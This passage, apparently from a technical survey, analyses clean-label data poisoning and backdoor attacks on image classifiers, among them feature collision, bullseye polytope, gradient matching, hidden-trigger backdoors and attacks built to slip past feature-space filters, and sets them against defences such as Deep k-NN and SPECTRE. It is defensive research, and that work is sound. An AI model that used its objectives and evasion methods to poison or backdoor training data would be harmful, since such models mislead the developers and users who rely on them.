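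A toy example shows how an image can be close to another in pixels and far from it in features. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, which we can scale to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a network has a single feature that adds them up with weights of +1 or −1:

f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ

The attacker changes every value by 2/255, upwards where the weight is +1 and downwards where it is −1. Each change raises the feature by 2/255, so the 3,072 changes together raise it by about 24. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the feature would typically move by only about 0.4.

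To see how large 24 is, suppose that pixel values in different photographs vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. The table compares the altered photograph with an unrelated one:

| Compared with the original photograph | Distance in pixels | Difference in the feature |
|---|---|---|
| The altered photograph | 0.4 | 24 |
| An unrelated photograph | about 20 | typically about 20 |

The altered photograph is about 45 times closer to the original in pixels than an unrelated photograph is, but it is slightly farther from the original in the feature than the unrelated photograph is.

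Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, and an attacker cannot move them all independently. But larger photographs have many more pixel values to change. In one version of their attack, Shafahi and colleagues limited the change in each value to 2 levels out of 255, and the attack still worked every time when they retrained only the network's last layer.

### One poison is enough when only the last layer is retrained

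Developers with few images of their own often take a public network and train only its last layer, keeping the others frozen. The frozen layers compute the same feature vectors throughout training, so the poison stays next to its target in feature space.

It is easy to see why this is dangerous. With two classes, the last layer gives each image a score s(x) = w · f(x) + c, which is positive for "frog" and negative for "aeroplane". If the poison and the target are a distance d apart in feature space, their scores can differ by at most ‖w‖d, so

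s(t) ≥ s(p) − ‖w‖d

Training raises s(p), because the poison's label is "frog". Once s(p) exceeds ‖w‖d, the score of the aeroplane has to be positive too.

The main test used a classifier that distinguished dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. The researchers added one poison image, retrained the last layer of InceptionV3, and repeated this with each of 1,099 test images as the target. The attack succeeded every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong class. Accuracy on the test images was 99.5% before the attack and fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points.

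The perfect success rate depends on the set-up, as Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge. The last layer had 2,048 features and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every label, including the poison's. The attack did much worse in a later benchmark that used ten classes of CIFAR-10 images, with 25 poisons among 2,500 training images. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) reports that feature collision succeeded 22% of the time when the attacker had the victim's exact network, and 4% to 7% of the time otherwise. A developer who uses a well-known public network without changing its frozen layers is therefore an easier victim than one whose weights are private.

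### Why training every layer weakens the attack

If the developer trains all the layers, the feature vector of a single poisoned frog image moves back among those of the other frogs, and the attack fails. The poison exploits a flaw in the early layers, which give a picture of a frog the features of an aeroplane. Training on the poison with its correct label corrects that flaw.

Poison also affects the two kinds of training differently. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer, the boundary between the classes turned by an average of 23 degrees. When they trained every layer, it turned by a fraction of a degree, even with 50 poisons. A successful attack on a fully trained network has to move the target's features in among those of the frog images.

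The attack used about 50 poisons made from different base images, each blended with a faint copy of the target at 30% opacity. This shared image content made it harder for the network to separate the poisons from the target. The network, a small one already trained on clean images, classified birds as dogs about 60% of the time when the poisons made up around 0.1% of the training set.

Every part of the attack was necessary. In separate tests, it failed when the researchers used one base image for all 50 poisons, left out the overlay, or kept the overlay but did not optimise the feature vectors.

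The overlay also makes the poisons easier to see. Where a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the target and 100 in the base image, a 30% overlay changes the base value by 30 levels, compared with 2 in the attack on the last layer. Shafahi and colleagues say the overlay is often hard to recognise at this opacity, but that some of their aeroplane-and-frog poisons do not look clean. They also expect an auditor to be more likely to notice the poisons side by side, so a mosaic of flagged images, like the one used with activation clustering, should also help.

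### Comparing each image's label with its neighbours

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, proposed a check that looks for the collision directly. It works as follows:

1. Take a network trained on clean images and use it to compute a feature vector for every image in the suspect collection.
2. For each image, find the k other images with the closest feature vectors.
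3. Count how often each label occurs among those k neighbours.
4. Keep the image if no other label is more common than its own. Otherwise remove it.
5. Train on the remaining images.

The nearest-neighbour check keeps an ordinary frog image because most of its neighbours in feature space are also frogs. It removes a feature collision poison labelled "frog" whose neighbours are mostly aeroplanes. A centroid filter compares an image only with its own class, but this check also uses the labels of nearby images from other classes.

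Peri and colleagues tested it on 16 sets of 50 poisons in CIFAR-10, all from attacks that had succeeded against an undefended network. They compared it with a centroid filter, random removal and a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of a class's feature vectors and flags whatever lies outside:

| Filter | Poisons removed, of 800 | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
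|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN, k = 5,000 | 799 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Distance from the class centroid | 395 | 1.0% | 50% |
| One-class SVM | 168 | 1.0% | 37.5% |
| Random removal | 84 | 10.0% | 12.5% |

Deep k-NN's result is excellent, although most of the images it removed were clean. In a collection of 50,000, 0.6% is about 300 clean images removed for every set of 50 poisons, a precision of about 14%. The centroid filter removed only 1% of each class, or about 50 frogs, so it could hardly have caught every poison. But only about half of the frogs it removed were poisons, which means many poisons were closer to the centroid than some clean frogs.

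### Which network should compute the features

Peri and colleagues ran this check with a network trained only on clean images. A network trained on the poisoned collection may have moved the poisons back among the frogs, where their neighbours have the same label and the check would miss them. Deep k-NN therefore needs a different kind of network from spectral signatures and activation clustering, which rely on a network that has learned the backdoor.

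A defender who has only the suspect collection can run the check with a public pretrained network. If the developer plans to freeze that network and train only a new last layer, it is also the right network to use, because the attack has to work in its feature space. A poison that collides with the target only in another network's feature space is much less likely to do harm. If the developer plans to train every layer, no single network gives the same assurance.

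The figure of 0.6% probably understates how many clean images a defender would lose, because the network in that test had already trained on the clean images being checked. Shafahi and colleagues report that this type of network classified all its training images correctly but only 74.5% of new ones, so its training images should have formed unusually neat groups, while the poisons were new to it. In another test by Peri and colleagues, on a different attack, the clean images were new to the networks, and the check removed 4.3% of them. Those networks were also much more accurate, at about 94%, so the check could well remove far more unfamiliar images when the network is weak.

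The defender can estimate how often the check removes clean images by adding to the collection some trusted images that the network has not trained on, running the check, and counting how many of those it removes.

### Choosing the number of neighbours

If k is too small, most of a poison's neighbours can be other poisons, and the check can miss it. Suppose n poisons surround the same aeroplane. Each has at most n − 1 other poisons among its neighbours. If k is more than 2n, fewer than half of the neighbours are poisons, and the check removes the poison if the rest are aeroplanes. For example, with 50 poisons and k = 101, at most 49 neighbours are poisons and at least 52 are aeroplanes.

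This reasoning assumes that the clean neighbours mostly share one label. If they came from several classes, "frog" could still be the most common label without being the majority. This did not happen in Peri and colleagues' tests, where the neighbours of a poison usually belonged to only two classes.

The defender doesn't know n and so has to choose a generous k, but a very large k causes the check to remove clean images. In a class of N aeroplanes, each image has at most N − 1 neighbours from its own class. If k is more than 2N, most of its neighbours must come from other classes, and the check may remove a clean aeroplane because one of those classes outnumbers the aeroplanes among its neighbours.

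Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the size of the largest class. They tested different values of k on a dataset with 50 images per class and five poisons. Protection was close to its maximum at k = 10, twice the number of poisons, and was complete for every network once k was above 50. Accuracy on clean test images fell slightly when k exceeded 100 and sharply when it exceeded 200.

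Limiting how many images each supplier can contribute makes it easier to choose k. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) advise in *MetaPoison* against letting any one source provide a large share of the training set, or even of a single class. If nobody can supply more than 50 images of a class, an attacker with one account can place at most 50 poisons there, and any k above 100 satisfies the rule. The limit is less useful if the attacker can open many accounts.

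### When some classes are small

The check works less well if the target belongs to a small class. If there are only 20 aeroplanes and 50 poisoned frogs around the target, most of a poison's neighbours may be other poisons, however large the defender makes k.

Peri and colleagues suggest copying the images of small classes before running the check. If the largest class has N images and another has n, they repeat each image in the smaller class N/n times. Without copying, the check stopped fewer attacks once the target's class was below about 70% the size of the others, whereas the check with copying stopped nearly all attacks at every class size tested.

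In that experiment, only the target's class was small. If the poisoned class is small too, copying its images also copies the poisons, and the duplicates count as each other's neighbours. When finding an image's neighbours, a defender could count at most one copy of each image from the same class, but Peri and colleagues did not test this. Copying also adds no variety. Twenty aeroplane images repeated 50 times still occupy only 20 points in feature space, and a target far from all of them may have few aeroplanes nearby.

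### Surrounding the target

Feature collision depends on a particular network and can leave visible traces of the target, which are both weaknesses for the attacker. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) altered images of hooks to collide with a target image of a fish in several networks at once. A fish's tail appeared in one of the altered hooks and almost a whole fish in another, because matching thousands of features in every network left little freedom in the pixels.

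Their alternative, the convex polytope attack, asks for less. The poisons only have to surround the target in feature space, so that its feature vector is a weighted average of theirs:

f(t) = Σ cⱼf(pⱼ), where every cⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ cⱼ = 1

A classifier with flat boundaries that labels all the poisons "frog" must then label the target "frog" as well. If every poison has a positive score, so does their weighted average:

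s(t) = Σ cⱼs(pⱼ) > 0

The poisons can be some distance from the target, and the target can move a little within the region they enclose, so the attack transfers better to networks the attacker has not seen. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, including five poisoned ships whose features surrounded those of a target frog. When they trained only the last layer, the attack succeeded about half the time or more on most of the eight networks, while feature collision never exceeded 50%. When they trained every layer, the attack almost always failed unless the poisons surrounded the target in several layers of the network at once.

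Aghakhani and colleagues noticed that the target often ended up near the edge of the enclosed region, where a small change in the network could put it outside. Their bullseye polytope attack instead tries to place the target at the centre, by making the plain average of the poisons' feature vectors match the target's:

f(t) ≈ (1/n) Σ f(pⱼ)

This raised the average success rate by up to 26.75 percentage points when all the layers were trained. The attack can also aim at the average of several photographs of the same object. In a test with cars, using five views of each car instead of one raised success on unseen views by more than 16 percentage points when only the last layer was trained. An attacker who knows what object the model will be shown may therefore succeed without knowing the angle.

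The benefit was much smaller when the attacker knew less. In the benchmark described above, bullseye polytope succeeded 85% of the time against the network the attacker had, but only 6% to 10% of the time against others. That attacker had one network to optimise against, whereas Aghakhani and colleagues used 18 in their main test on the last layer.

### Polytope poisons still have the wrong neighbours

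Polytope poisons can be further from the target in feature space than collision poisons, but to surround a frog, poisoned ships generally have to be among the frogs and away from the other ships. Peri and colleagues tested Deep k-NN on 102 sets of five polytope poisons and caught all 510. The centroid filter caught 509, but it removed 9.1% of the clean images, compared with 4.3% for Deep k-NN.

The one-class SVM caught 114 of the poisons and stopped 29.9% of the attacks, but removing 10% of the images at random stopped 33.2%. Random removal has a 41% chance of removing at least one of five poisons, and losing even one may ruin a small polytope. Papers that publish a defence's success rate against an attack with few poisons should therefore also report the rate for random removal.

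Another option is to make the features harder to manipulate. Peri and colleagues did this with adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it. It stopped 98.6% of the polytope attacks without removing any images, but accuracy dropped from about 94% to 85%. Abbasi and colleagues mention another proposal, to train public networks to have wider gaps between classes in feature space.

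### Adding more poisons

Bullseye polytope is harder to filter, particularly with more poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues ran Deep k-NN on collections of 500 images in ten classes, with the following results:

| Neighbours (k) | Poisons removed, of 5 | Attack success rate, 5 poisons | Poisons removed, of 10 | Attack success rate, 10 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | 42.5% | – | 57.8% |
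| 1 | 3.2 | 20.5% | 4.3 | 49.3% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 14.8% | 3.9 | 46.8% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0% | 6.5 | 26.5% |
| 18 | 5.0 | 0% | 9.5 | 3.0% |
| 22 | 5.0 | 0% | 9.9 | 0.3% |

These results fit the rule for k closely. Five poisons needed a k of about 10, and ten needed about 20. Increasing k from 10 to 22 had no obvious downside here, because it hardly changed the number of clean images removed, which was about 21 (4.3%) in both series.

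Aghakhani and colleagues criticise the check for its low precision, which was about 19% with five poisons and 32% with ten. Precision was bound to be low with so few poisons, so the false positive rate of 4.3% is a better measure of how much clean data the check removes. Losing 21 clean images matters more in a small collection, where they may be a large part of the training data.

The centroid filter was much less effective against larger attacks. With 25 poisons, removing 40% of the collection reduced the attack success rate only from 75% to 70%.

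Deep k-NN misses most of the poisons when they outnumber the clean images in the target's true class. It is also weaker when the target doesn't belong to any of the model's classes. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this with an attack meant to make a model with no flower class label pictures of flowers as "ship". With k = 50, the attack succeeded 66% of the time. Stopping it completely required a k of more than 150, which removed over 70 of the 500 images, including 45 clean ones.

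That test apparently used 25 poisons, so k = 50 should have been about enough under the usual rule. But a flower has no group of clean flowers around it. A poison's neighbours might be 24 other poisoned "ships" and 26 clean images from several classes, so "ship" is still the most common label. The k that finally worked was more than three times the class size, well outside the range that Peri and colleagues recommend. This is a realistic problem for security systems, where an attacker may want an unfamiliar object accepted as something harmless.

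A defender could replace the most-common-label rule with a stricter one, such as removing any image that shares a label with fewer than half of its neighbours. This would remove the poison in the example, since only 24 of its 50 neighbours are "ships". It would also remove more clean images near the boundaries between classes, and neither group reports how many.

### Attackers who know about the check

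These experiments do not show how Deep k-NN would perform against an attacker who plans for it. Aghakhani and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know about the check. They suggest even a naive attacker could add poisons near the existing ones, and the results with ten poisons show why this might work against a small k. Peri and colleagues cite earlier work on attackers who know k, but they tested only attacks designed without their filter in mind. They call for more adaptive attacks.

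The attacker could also add the check to the objective by requiring every poison to keep enough neighbours with its own label. For a plain feature collision, this conflicts with the main aim, because the poison has to be next to an aeroplane whose neighbours are mostly aeroplanes. The conflict is weaker if the target is an outlier with few neighbours of its own class, and Shafahi and colleagues found in their tests that outliers were easier targets. A polytope attacker has even more freedom, because the poisons can be far from the target as long as they surround it. The check's perfect scores against ordinary polytope attacks are therefore not good evidence that it would stop an adaptive one.

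Hidden-trigger backdoors, which reuse the collision objective with a marked image in place of the single target, raise similar problems for feature filters.

### Attacks that do not need a collision

A collision is only an indirect way to get what the attacker wants, which is a trained model that misclassifies the target. MetaPoison aims at this directly. It looks for a set of poisons P that solves

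P* = argmin over P of L(f_θ*(P)(t), "frog"), where θ*(P) = argmin over θ of the training loss on the clean images and P

Here f_θ is the whole network and t is still the aeroplane. The expression on the right represents training a model on the poisoned collection, and the left measures how far that model is from calling the aeroplane a frog. Solving this exactly would require repeating the whole training run after every small change to the poisons, so Huang and colleagues simulate a few training steps on a range of partly trained networks.

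With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, MetaPoison succeeded 40% to 90% of the time against networks trained from scratch, depending on the network and the classes. Feature collision succeeded 0% of the time in the same setting. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, MetaPoison also succeeded more than 15% of the time on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its network and training settings.

When Huang and colleagues plotted the feature vectors from a successful attack with five poisons, the poisons did not overlap the target or lie within its class. They suggest this may make neighbour checks less effective, but they did not test this with Deep k-NN. The plot shows only two directions in feature space, and the poisons could be unusual in others.

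MetaPoison can use poisons with the same label as the target. In one test, altered bird images made a model misclassify an unaltered bird image. Poisoning 10% of the training set was enough for this to work every time. A nearest-neighbour check would flag few of these poisons, because a poisoned bird image among other bird images has the same label as its neighbours.

### Matching the effect on training

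*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to attack networks trained from scratch using less computation. If the attacker could add the aeroplane to the training set with the label "frog", training would shift the weights in whatever direction made "frog" more likely for that picture. Gradient matching alters real frog images so that training on them shifts the weights in nearly the same direction.

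To make this precise, write g_adv for the gradient of the loss on the mislabelled aeroplane, which is the direction in weight space that raises this loss fastest. Write g_p for the sum of the gradients of the loss on the poisons, each with its correct label. The attacker minimises

1 − (g_adv · g_p) / (‖g_adv‖ ‖g_p‖)

This is zero when the two gradients point the same way. A training step of size α on the poisons then changes the loss on the mislabelled aeroplane by about −α g_adv · g_p, so the model moves towards "frog" even though the aeroplane is never in the training set. The gradients have to match at many points during training, but the attacker matches them for only one set of weights. Geiping and colleagues found that the match carried over to new networks well enough for the attack to succeed.

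They compared several objectives on CIFAR-10 by training networks from scratch with 1% of the images poisoned:

| Objective | Attack success rate, six-layer network | Attack success rate, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
| Bullseye polytope | 79% | 4% |
| Feature collision | 53% | 1% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 43% |

The collision-based attacks almost completely failed on ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, but did quite well on the shallow one. Depth may not be the only reason, since the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 32 levels on the shallow network but only 16 on ResNet-18. Collision-based attacks can still succeed when a developer trains from scratch. In the benchmark that Aghakhani and colleagues report, bullseye polytope succeeded 44% of the time on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 32% for gradient matching.

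Gradient matching also worked on the full ImageNet collection of more than a million photographs. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of the images, changed no pixel value by more than 8 levels, and caused the intended error 80% of the time.

Their poisons did not collide with the target. The poisons' distances in feature space to the target and to the centre of their own class were distributed much like those of clean images, so filters based on these distances did little better than random guessing. A poisoned frog image whose features stay among those of other frogs also passes Deep k-NN, since most of its neighbours share its label.

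Geiping and colleagues had more success with differentially private training, which adds noise and limits how much any single image can affect the weights. But getting the attack success rate below 15% reduced accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, which few developers would accept.

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) says that the effect of feature-space attacks gradually wears off if the developer retrains the model on new clean data. Retraining could therefore weaken any poisons the developer missed, but one extra round may not be enough, and the developer cannot easily test for the effect without knowing the target.

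### Starting from a few known poisons

Results from a newer defence, *SAGE* (2026), suggest that gradient-matching poisons have something in common. SAGE starts from a small set of images that the defender has verified as clean or poisoned, then classifies the rest by their similarity to these examples in a learned feature space. In tests on CIFAR-10 against feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching, it found at least 480 of 500 poisons on average and reduced the attack success rate to 5% or less.

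SAGE also kept most of the clean images. Against gradient matching, it removed fewer than 900 images on average, so it lost at most about 420 clean images, under 1% of the collection. An older defence called EPIC removed more than 19,000 images.

The main difficulty is getting verified poisons. Reviewers miss most clean-label backdoor images and would probably find feature collision poisons hard to identify too. A defender might have some examples after an incident, or could make them by running known attacks on trusted images, but examples of one attack may not resemble the poisons from another. SAGE was also weaker on Tiny ImageNet, where it found only 126 of 250 bullseye polytope poisons, though the attack success rate still fell from 30% to 10%.

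## Backdoors designed to blend with clean images in feature space

Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE all assume latent separability, meaning that the poisoned and clean images of a class form distinct groups in feature space. Gradient-matching poisons don't form such groups, but they only have to change the prediction for a single image. A backdoor has to work on any image with the trigger, so the network must respond strongly to the trigger, which seems likely to separate the poisoned images from the clean ones. Several research teams have tried to design backdoors that avoid this separation.

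### Correct labels need difficult images

Turner and colleagues' clean-label backdoor, which they call label-consistent, puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. The attack mostly fails unless the attacker first makes the images harder to recognise.

In the more effective of two methods for doing so, the attacker looks for the small change that most confuses a separate network:

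x_adv = argmax over x′ of L(f_θ(x′), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original bird, y is the label "bird" and ε limits the size of the change. The result still looks like a bird to a person, but it raises a network's score for some other class.

Altering the birds greatly reduces the number of poisons an attacker needs. With unaltered birds, the attack was ineffective with fewer than 300 poisons in a class of 5,000, but with altered ones, 75 poisons gave a success rate above 50% on half of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Larger alterations made the attack stronger but the labels less plausible. Turner and colleagues chose a limit at which every image they inspected still fitted its label, although they did not have independent reviewers check the images.

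The other method, which uses an image generator to blend the bird towards another class, worked less well. Turner and colleagues suggest that blended images are blurry and contain little clear evidence of any class. On this account, the network can fit them by learning only a weak link between trigger and label, which fails at test time when the trigger is added to a clear image of a frog. A test with random noise supports this explanation, as adding a little noise to the poisoned images generally strengthened the attack, while adding a lot weakened it.

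A successful clean-label backdoor therefore needs a trigger signal strong enough to outweigh evidence for another class. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every image in a class, the network relied on the trigger so completely that it misclassified all the unmarked test images of that class. Correct labels help these poisons get past human reviewers, but such a strong signal should be easy to find in feature space. In a later test, reported in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) planted 150 of these poisons in CIFAR-10. SPECTRE, a feature-space filter, removed all of them and cut the attack success rate from 93.6% to 1.6%.

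Turner and colleagues also found that an attacker can use a faint trigger in the training images and a bold one against the trained model. In every class where the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, the bold version almost always worked. A defender who finds a faint pattern and tests the model with it could badly underestimate the danger.

### Keeping the trigger out of the training set

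*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* describes poisons that have correct labels and don't contain the trigger at all. The attack adapts the feature collision objective, with a marked frog in place of the single target image:

z = argmin over z of ‖f(z) − f(s)‖², subject to ‖z − t‖∞ < ε

The poison z has nearly the same pixels as an ordinary bird image t, but its feature vector is close to that of s, an image of a frog with the trigger on it. The developer trains on z with the label "bird". When the trained model receives a new frog image with the trigger, the image's features are close to those of the poisons, so the model may classify it as a bird. The attacker makes many poisons that match the features of many different frog images with the trigger, so that the backdoor also works on new frogs and with the trigger in new positions.

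The researchers tested this on ten random pairs of ImageNet classes. They took a public network, retrained only its last layer to tell the two classes apart, and put 100 poisoned images among 800 clean images of the target class. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 98.2%. When they added a trigger covering less than 2% of the picture to images of the other class, accuracy on those images was 43.7%, compared with 98.7% for a model trained without poisons. A dirty-label backdoor with the same number of poisons did about as well, reducing accuracy to 42.4%.

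Like other collision attacks, this one weakens when the developer retrains more layers. In a version aimed at an earlier layer, accuracy on marked images was 50.4% with only the last layer retrained and 64.6% with the last three retrained. The attack also works best when the attacker picks one source class. With 20 classes, the model classified marked images from the chosen source class as the target class 69.3% of the time, compared with 30.7% for marked images from any class and 5% by chance.

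The researchers then ran spectral signatures on the poisoned class, which they specified in advance to make detection easier. The filter flagged 135 images in each of the ten pairs. The researchers describe these as 135 out of 800, but their table lists 800 clean images and 100 poisons, and 135 is exactly 15% of 900. In eight pairs, none of the flagged images was a poison. In the other two, the filter found 55 and 8 of the 100 poisons.

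This is worse than guessing, since flagging 15% of the images at random would find about 15 poisons per pair, and the chance of finding none is less than one in a million. The researchers attribute the failure to a lack of separation between poisons and clean images, but that alone would give results close to chance. Along the direction the filter used, the poisons must have been closer to the class average than most clean images were. Perhaps the main direction of variation reflected natural differences between photographs, such as the background, and the poisons varied little in these. SPECTRE's rescaling is meant to address this problem, but SPECTRE did not exist at the time.

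Freezing the early layers probably contributed too. Spectral signatures relies on training to amplify the trigger, which cannot happen in layers that don't train.

A filter that compares classes might do better. The clean models still classified nearly all marked images correctly, so a poison whose features match those of a marked frog should have many frogs among its nearest neighbours, which is what deep k-NN checks for. Deep k-NN could still fail if the limit on pixel changes lets the poisons' features move only part of the way towards those of the frogs. The researchers tested only spectral signatures.

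### Why poisons usually form a separate group

Hidden-trigger poisons were tested mainly on networks with frozen layers. Qi and colleagues asked whether a backdoor attack can keep poisoned images from separating from clean ones in feature space when the developer trains the whole network from scratch and the attacker supplies only images and labels.

They give two reasons, which they call heuristic, why poisons usually separate. The first builds on the point by Tran and colleagues that training amplifies the trigger until it overpowers everything else in the picture. The second is that the network learns two unrelated tasks, recognising birds by their appearance and poisons by their trigger, and nothing in training encourages it to give the two groups similar feature vectors.

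Both reasons depend on the trigger being enough to predict the label. Qi and colleagues remove this condition by adding images that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. A network that always predicted "bird" when the trigger was present would get these images wrong, so it has to use the rest of the image too. A poison's feature vector then reflects both the trigger and the image's content. The trigger also varies between poisons, which makes their feature vectors less likely to cluster, and it is stronger at test time than in training, which partly offsets its weaker link to the label.

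Tang and colleagues had used correctly labelled marked images for their source-specific backdoor, where the network can learn the rule that the trigger means "bird" only on a frog. Qi and colleagues found that this attack's poisoned images still formed a visible group when the network trained with the usual random crops and flips, and that SCAn and SPECTRE both removed all of them. The newer attack picks at random which marked images to mislabel, so the network has no such rule to learn.

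### What four filters removed

Qi and colleagues tested two versions of their attack on CIFAR-10. One blends a faint second picture into the whole photograph, and the other uses small patches. They compared them with six older backdoors, using 150 poisons with the target label each time, or 0.3% of the collection. The table shows the share of these poisons that each filter removed, and how often the new attacks succeeded after retraining:

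| Filter | Ordinary blended trigger, removed | New blended attack, removed | New patch attack, removed | New blended attack, success afterwards | New patch attack, success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 53.8% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 62.0% | 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 0% | 0% | 76.0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0% | 0% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
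| SPECTRE | 96.4% | 6.9% | 0% | 69.0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE gives the clearest evidence that the new design matters, because it removed at least 96.4% of the poisons from every older attack but almost none from the new ones. The results for activation clustering and SCAn are much weaker evidence, because these methods also removed nothing from the attack with an ordinary blended trigger. Spectral signatures still had some success against the new attacks. It discarded 4.5% of the clean images and caught a larger share of the poisons than the roughly 4.5% that random removal at that rate would have caught.

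The patch attack used different triggers from the older patch backdoor, so Qi and colleagues also tested the new triggers without the correctly labelled images that carried them. SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poisons in that test, but none when those images were included.

Changing the blended attack to avoid the filters lowered its success rate from 89.0% to 76.5%. The patch attack's success rate fell only slightly, from 100% to 98.8%, when the extra images were added to the same triggers.

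These figures are averages over three training runs, and in some cases the individual runs were probably all-or-nothing. Activation clustering, for example, removed 33.3% of Turner and colleagues' clean-label poisons, and the attack still had a success rate of 62.2%. One run in which the filter removed every poison and two in which it removed none would give about the same averages.

SPECTRE may also have scored zero partly because of how it chooses a class. It removes images only from the class it judges to be poisoned, and here it removed 225. Picking that many at random from the right class would have removed about seven poisons. Removing none suggests that SPECTRE chose the wrong class, or that the poisons scored lower than most clean images. A defender could apply SPECTRE to every class, but this would discard around ten times as many images.

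### Limits of the new attacks

The choice of network made a large difference. Spectral signatures removed 59.3% of the blended poisons and 53.3% of the patch poisons with VGG-16, but only about 3% with MobileNet-V2. Running a filter on two or three different networks seems worthwhile, because it may catch poisons with one network that it misses with another. Half the poisons could still be enough for a backdoor, however, and Qi and colleagues did not report success rates after this filtering.

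Results also varied by dataset. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, SPECTRE removed all the poisoned images for two ordinary backdoors and none for the new ones. On German traffic signs, it also removed none for three of the four ordinary backdoors, so its failure against the new attacks there is little evidence that those attacks are stealthier.

The attacks also depend on keeping the number of poisons moderate. The filters began to work much better as that number approached 1,000, or 2% of CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues explain that the network then learns a strong signal for the trigger despite the correctly labelled images.

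Even at their best, the attacks don't make poisoned and clean images identical. Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to draw the best flat boundary between the two groups, and found that the groups still differed, though much less than usual. A defender can't draw this boundary without that knowledge, but might be able to approximate it after finding a few of the poisoned images.

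These poisons are also easier to find by their labels. The marked images come from all ten classes, so about 135 of the 150 poisons have a wrong label. If reviewers performed like the professional labellers described earlier, they would catch about 120 of those. It is unclear whether the remaining 30 or so poisons would be enough for this attack. An attack with only 50 ordinary blended poisons still succeeded 69.7% of the time. Reviewing all 50,000 images at 3.3 seconds each would take about 46 hours, so a defender would probably rank them by loss first. The correctly labelled marked images give reviewers more chances to notice the trigger, and Qi and colleagues concede that their patches may be easier to see.

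A defender can also try to repair the trained model. Neural Cleanse cut the success rate of the patch attack to 2.2% but left the blended attack at 72.4%. Another repair method, neural attention distillation, cut both success rates to below 20% but also lowered accuracy on clean images from about 92% to 81%.

### Attackers who control the training

An attacker who runs the training can hide a backdoor much more thoroughly. In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019), Tan and Shokri train the network against a second one, called a discriminator. The discriminator looks at a feature vector and guesses whether it came from a clean or a marked image. The main network learns to classify images and also to make the discriminator fail. In general form, the attacker minimises

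L(θ) + λ · d(p_c, p_b)

where L(θ) is the ordinary loss, p_c and p_b are the distributions of feature vectors for clean and marked images, d measures how different they are, and λ sets how much this matters. If the second term gets close to zero, a filter that looks only at these vectors has nothing left to find.

Qi and colleagues place *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (2021), by Doan, Lao and Li, in the same category. They accept that such attacks can make poisoned and clean images completely indistinguishable in feature space, but only if the attacker controls the whole training process. The attacker has to add a term to the training loss, which someone who only supplies images cannot do.

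*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that a malicious trainer can produce a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one but misclassifies any input after a slight change that only someone with a secret key can compute. Checking that the trainer ran the right program does not rule out a backdoor, because the trainer can hide it in the random numbers the program uses.

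A developer who trains their own model on outside images is not exposed to these attacks. But many feature filters can run on a network that somebody else trained. A supplier who controls both the images and that network could train it to give the poisons the same features as clean images, so the defender should not get both from the same supplier.

### A test of poisons matched to clean features

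An attacker without control over training can try to imitate this by training their own network, altering the poisons until their features look clean in that network, and releasing the images. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, tested such an attack on a defence called Trapping and Removing (TR).

TR does not look for poisoned images. It changes the training so that the backdoor ends up in a part of the network that the developer can throw away:

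1. Add a small side branch that runs from the image straight to the final classifier, next to the main network.
2. Train both together. A trigger is easier to learn than the appearance of a bird, so the side branch picks up the backdoor early.
3. Add terms to the loss that push the two branches towards different features and different predictions, so that the main network does not learn the backdoor later.
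4. Delete the side branch.

The designers compared the two feature spaces after a single pass through the data. Most of the marked images formed a tight cluster in the side branch but were scattered in the main network, often near images of their true class. So whether poisoned images cluster can depend on the size of the network and how long it has trained.

TR cut the average success rate of ten backdoor attacks on an 18-layer network from 94.54% to 0.44% on CIFAR-10, and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. None of the attacks was designed to evade TR.

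In the feature-matching test, the attacker looked for a small change δ to each poison that maximises

cos(S(x + δ), S(x))

where S gives the feature vector and cos is the cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction. The attack had a success rate of 80.84%. After training with TR, the rate was 1.90%, and accuracy on clean images had risen from 75.58% to 90.03%. Zhu and colleagues explain that the attacker's special loss creates the resemblance to clean images, and that this resemblance is hard to transfer to a new model trained without that loss.

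The explanation is plausible, because the pixel changes depend on one particular network and the developer starts again with different weights. However, the published results don't isolate this effect. The 80.84% seems to come from the network that the attacker trained along with the poisons, since an ordinary network of this type reaches about 91% accuracy, not 75.58%. Zhu and colleagues do not report the attack success rate for an ordinary new network trained on the same poisons without TR. That figure would help show whether the attack success rate fell because of TR or because the poisons are weak on new networks.

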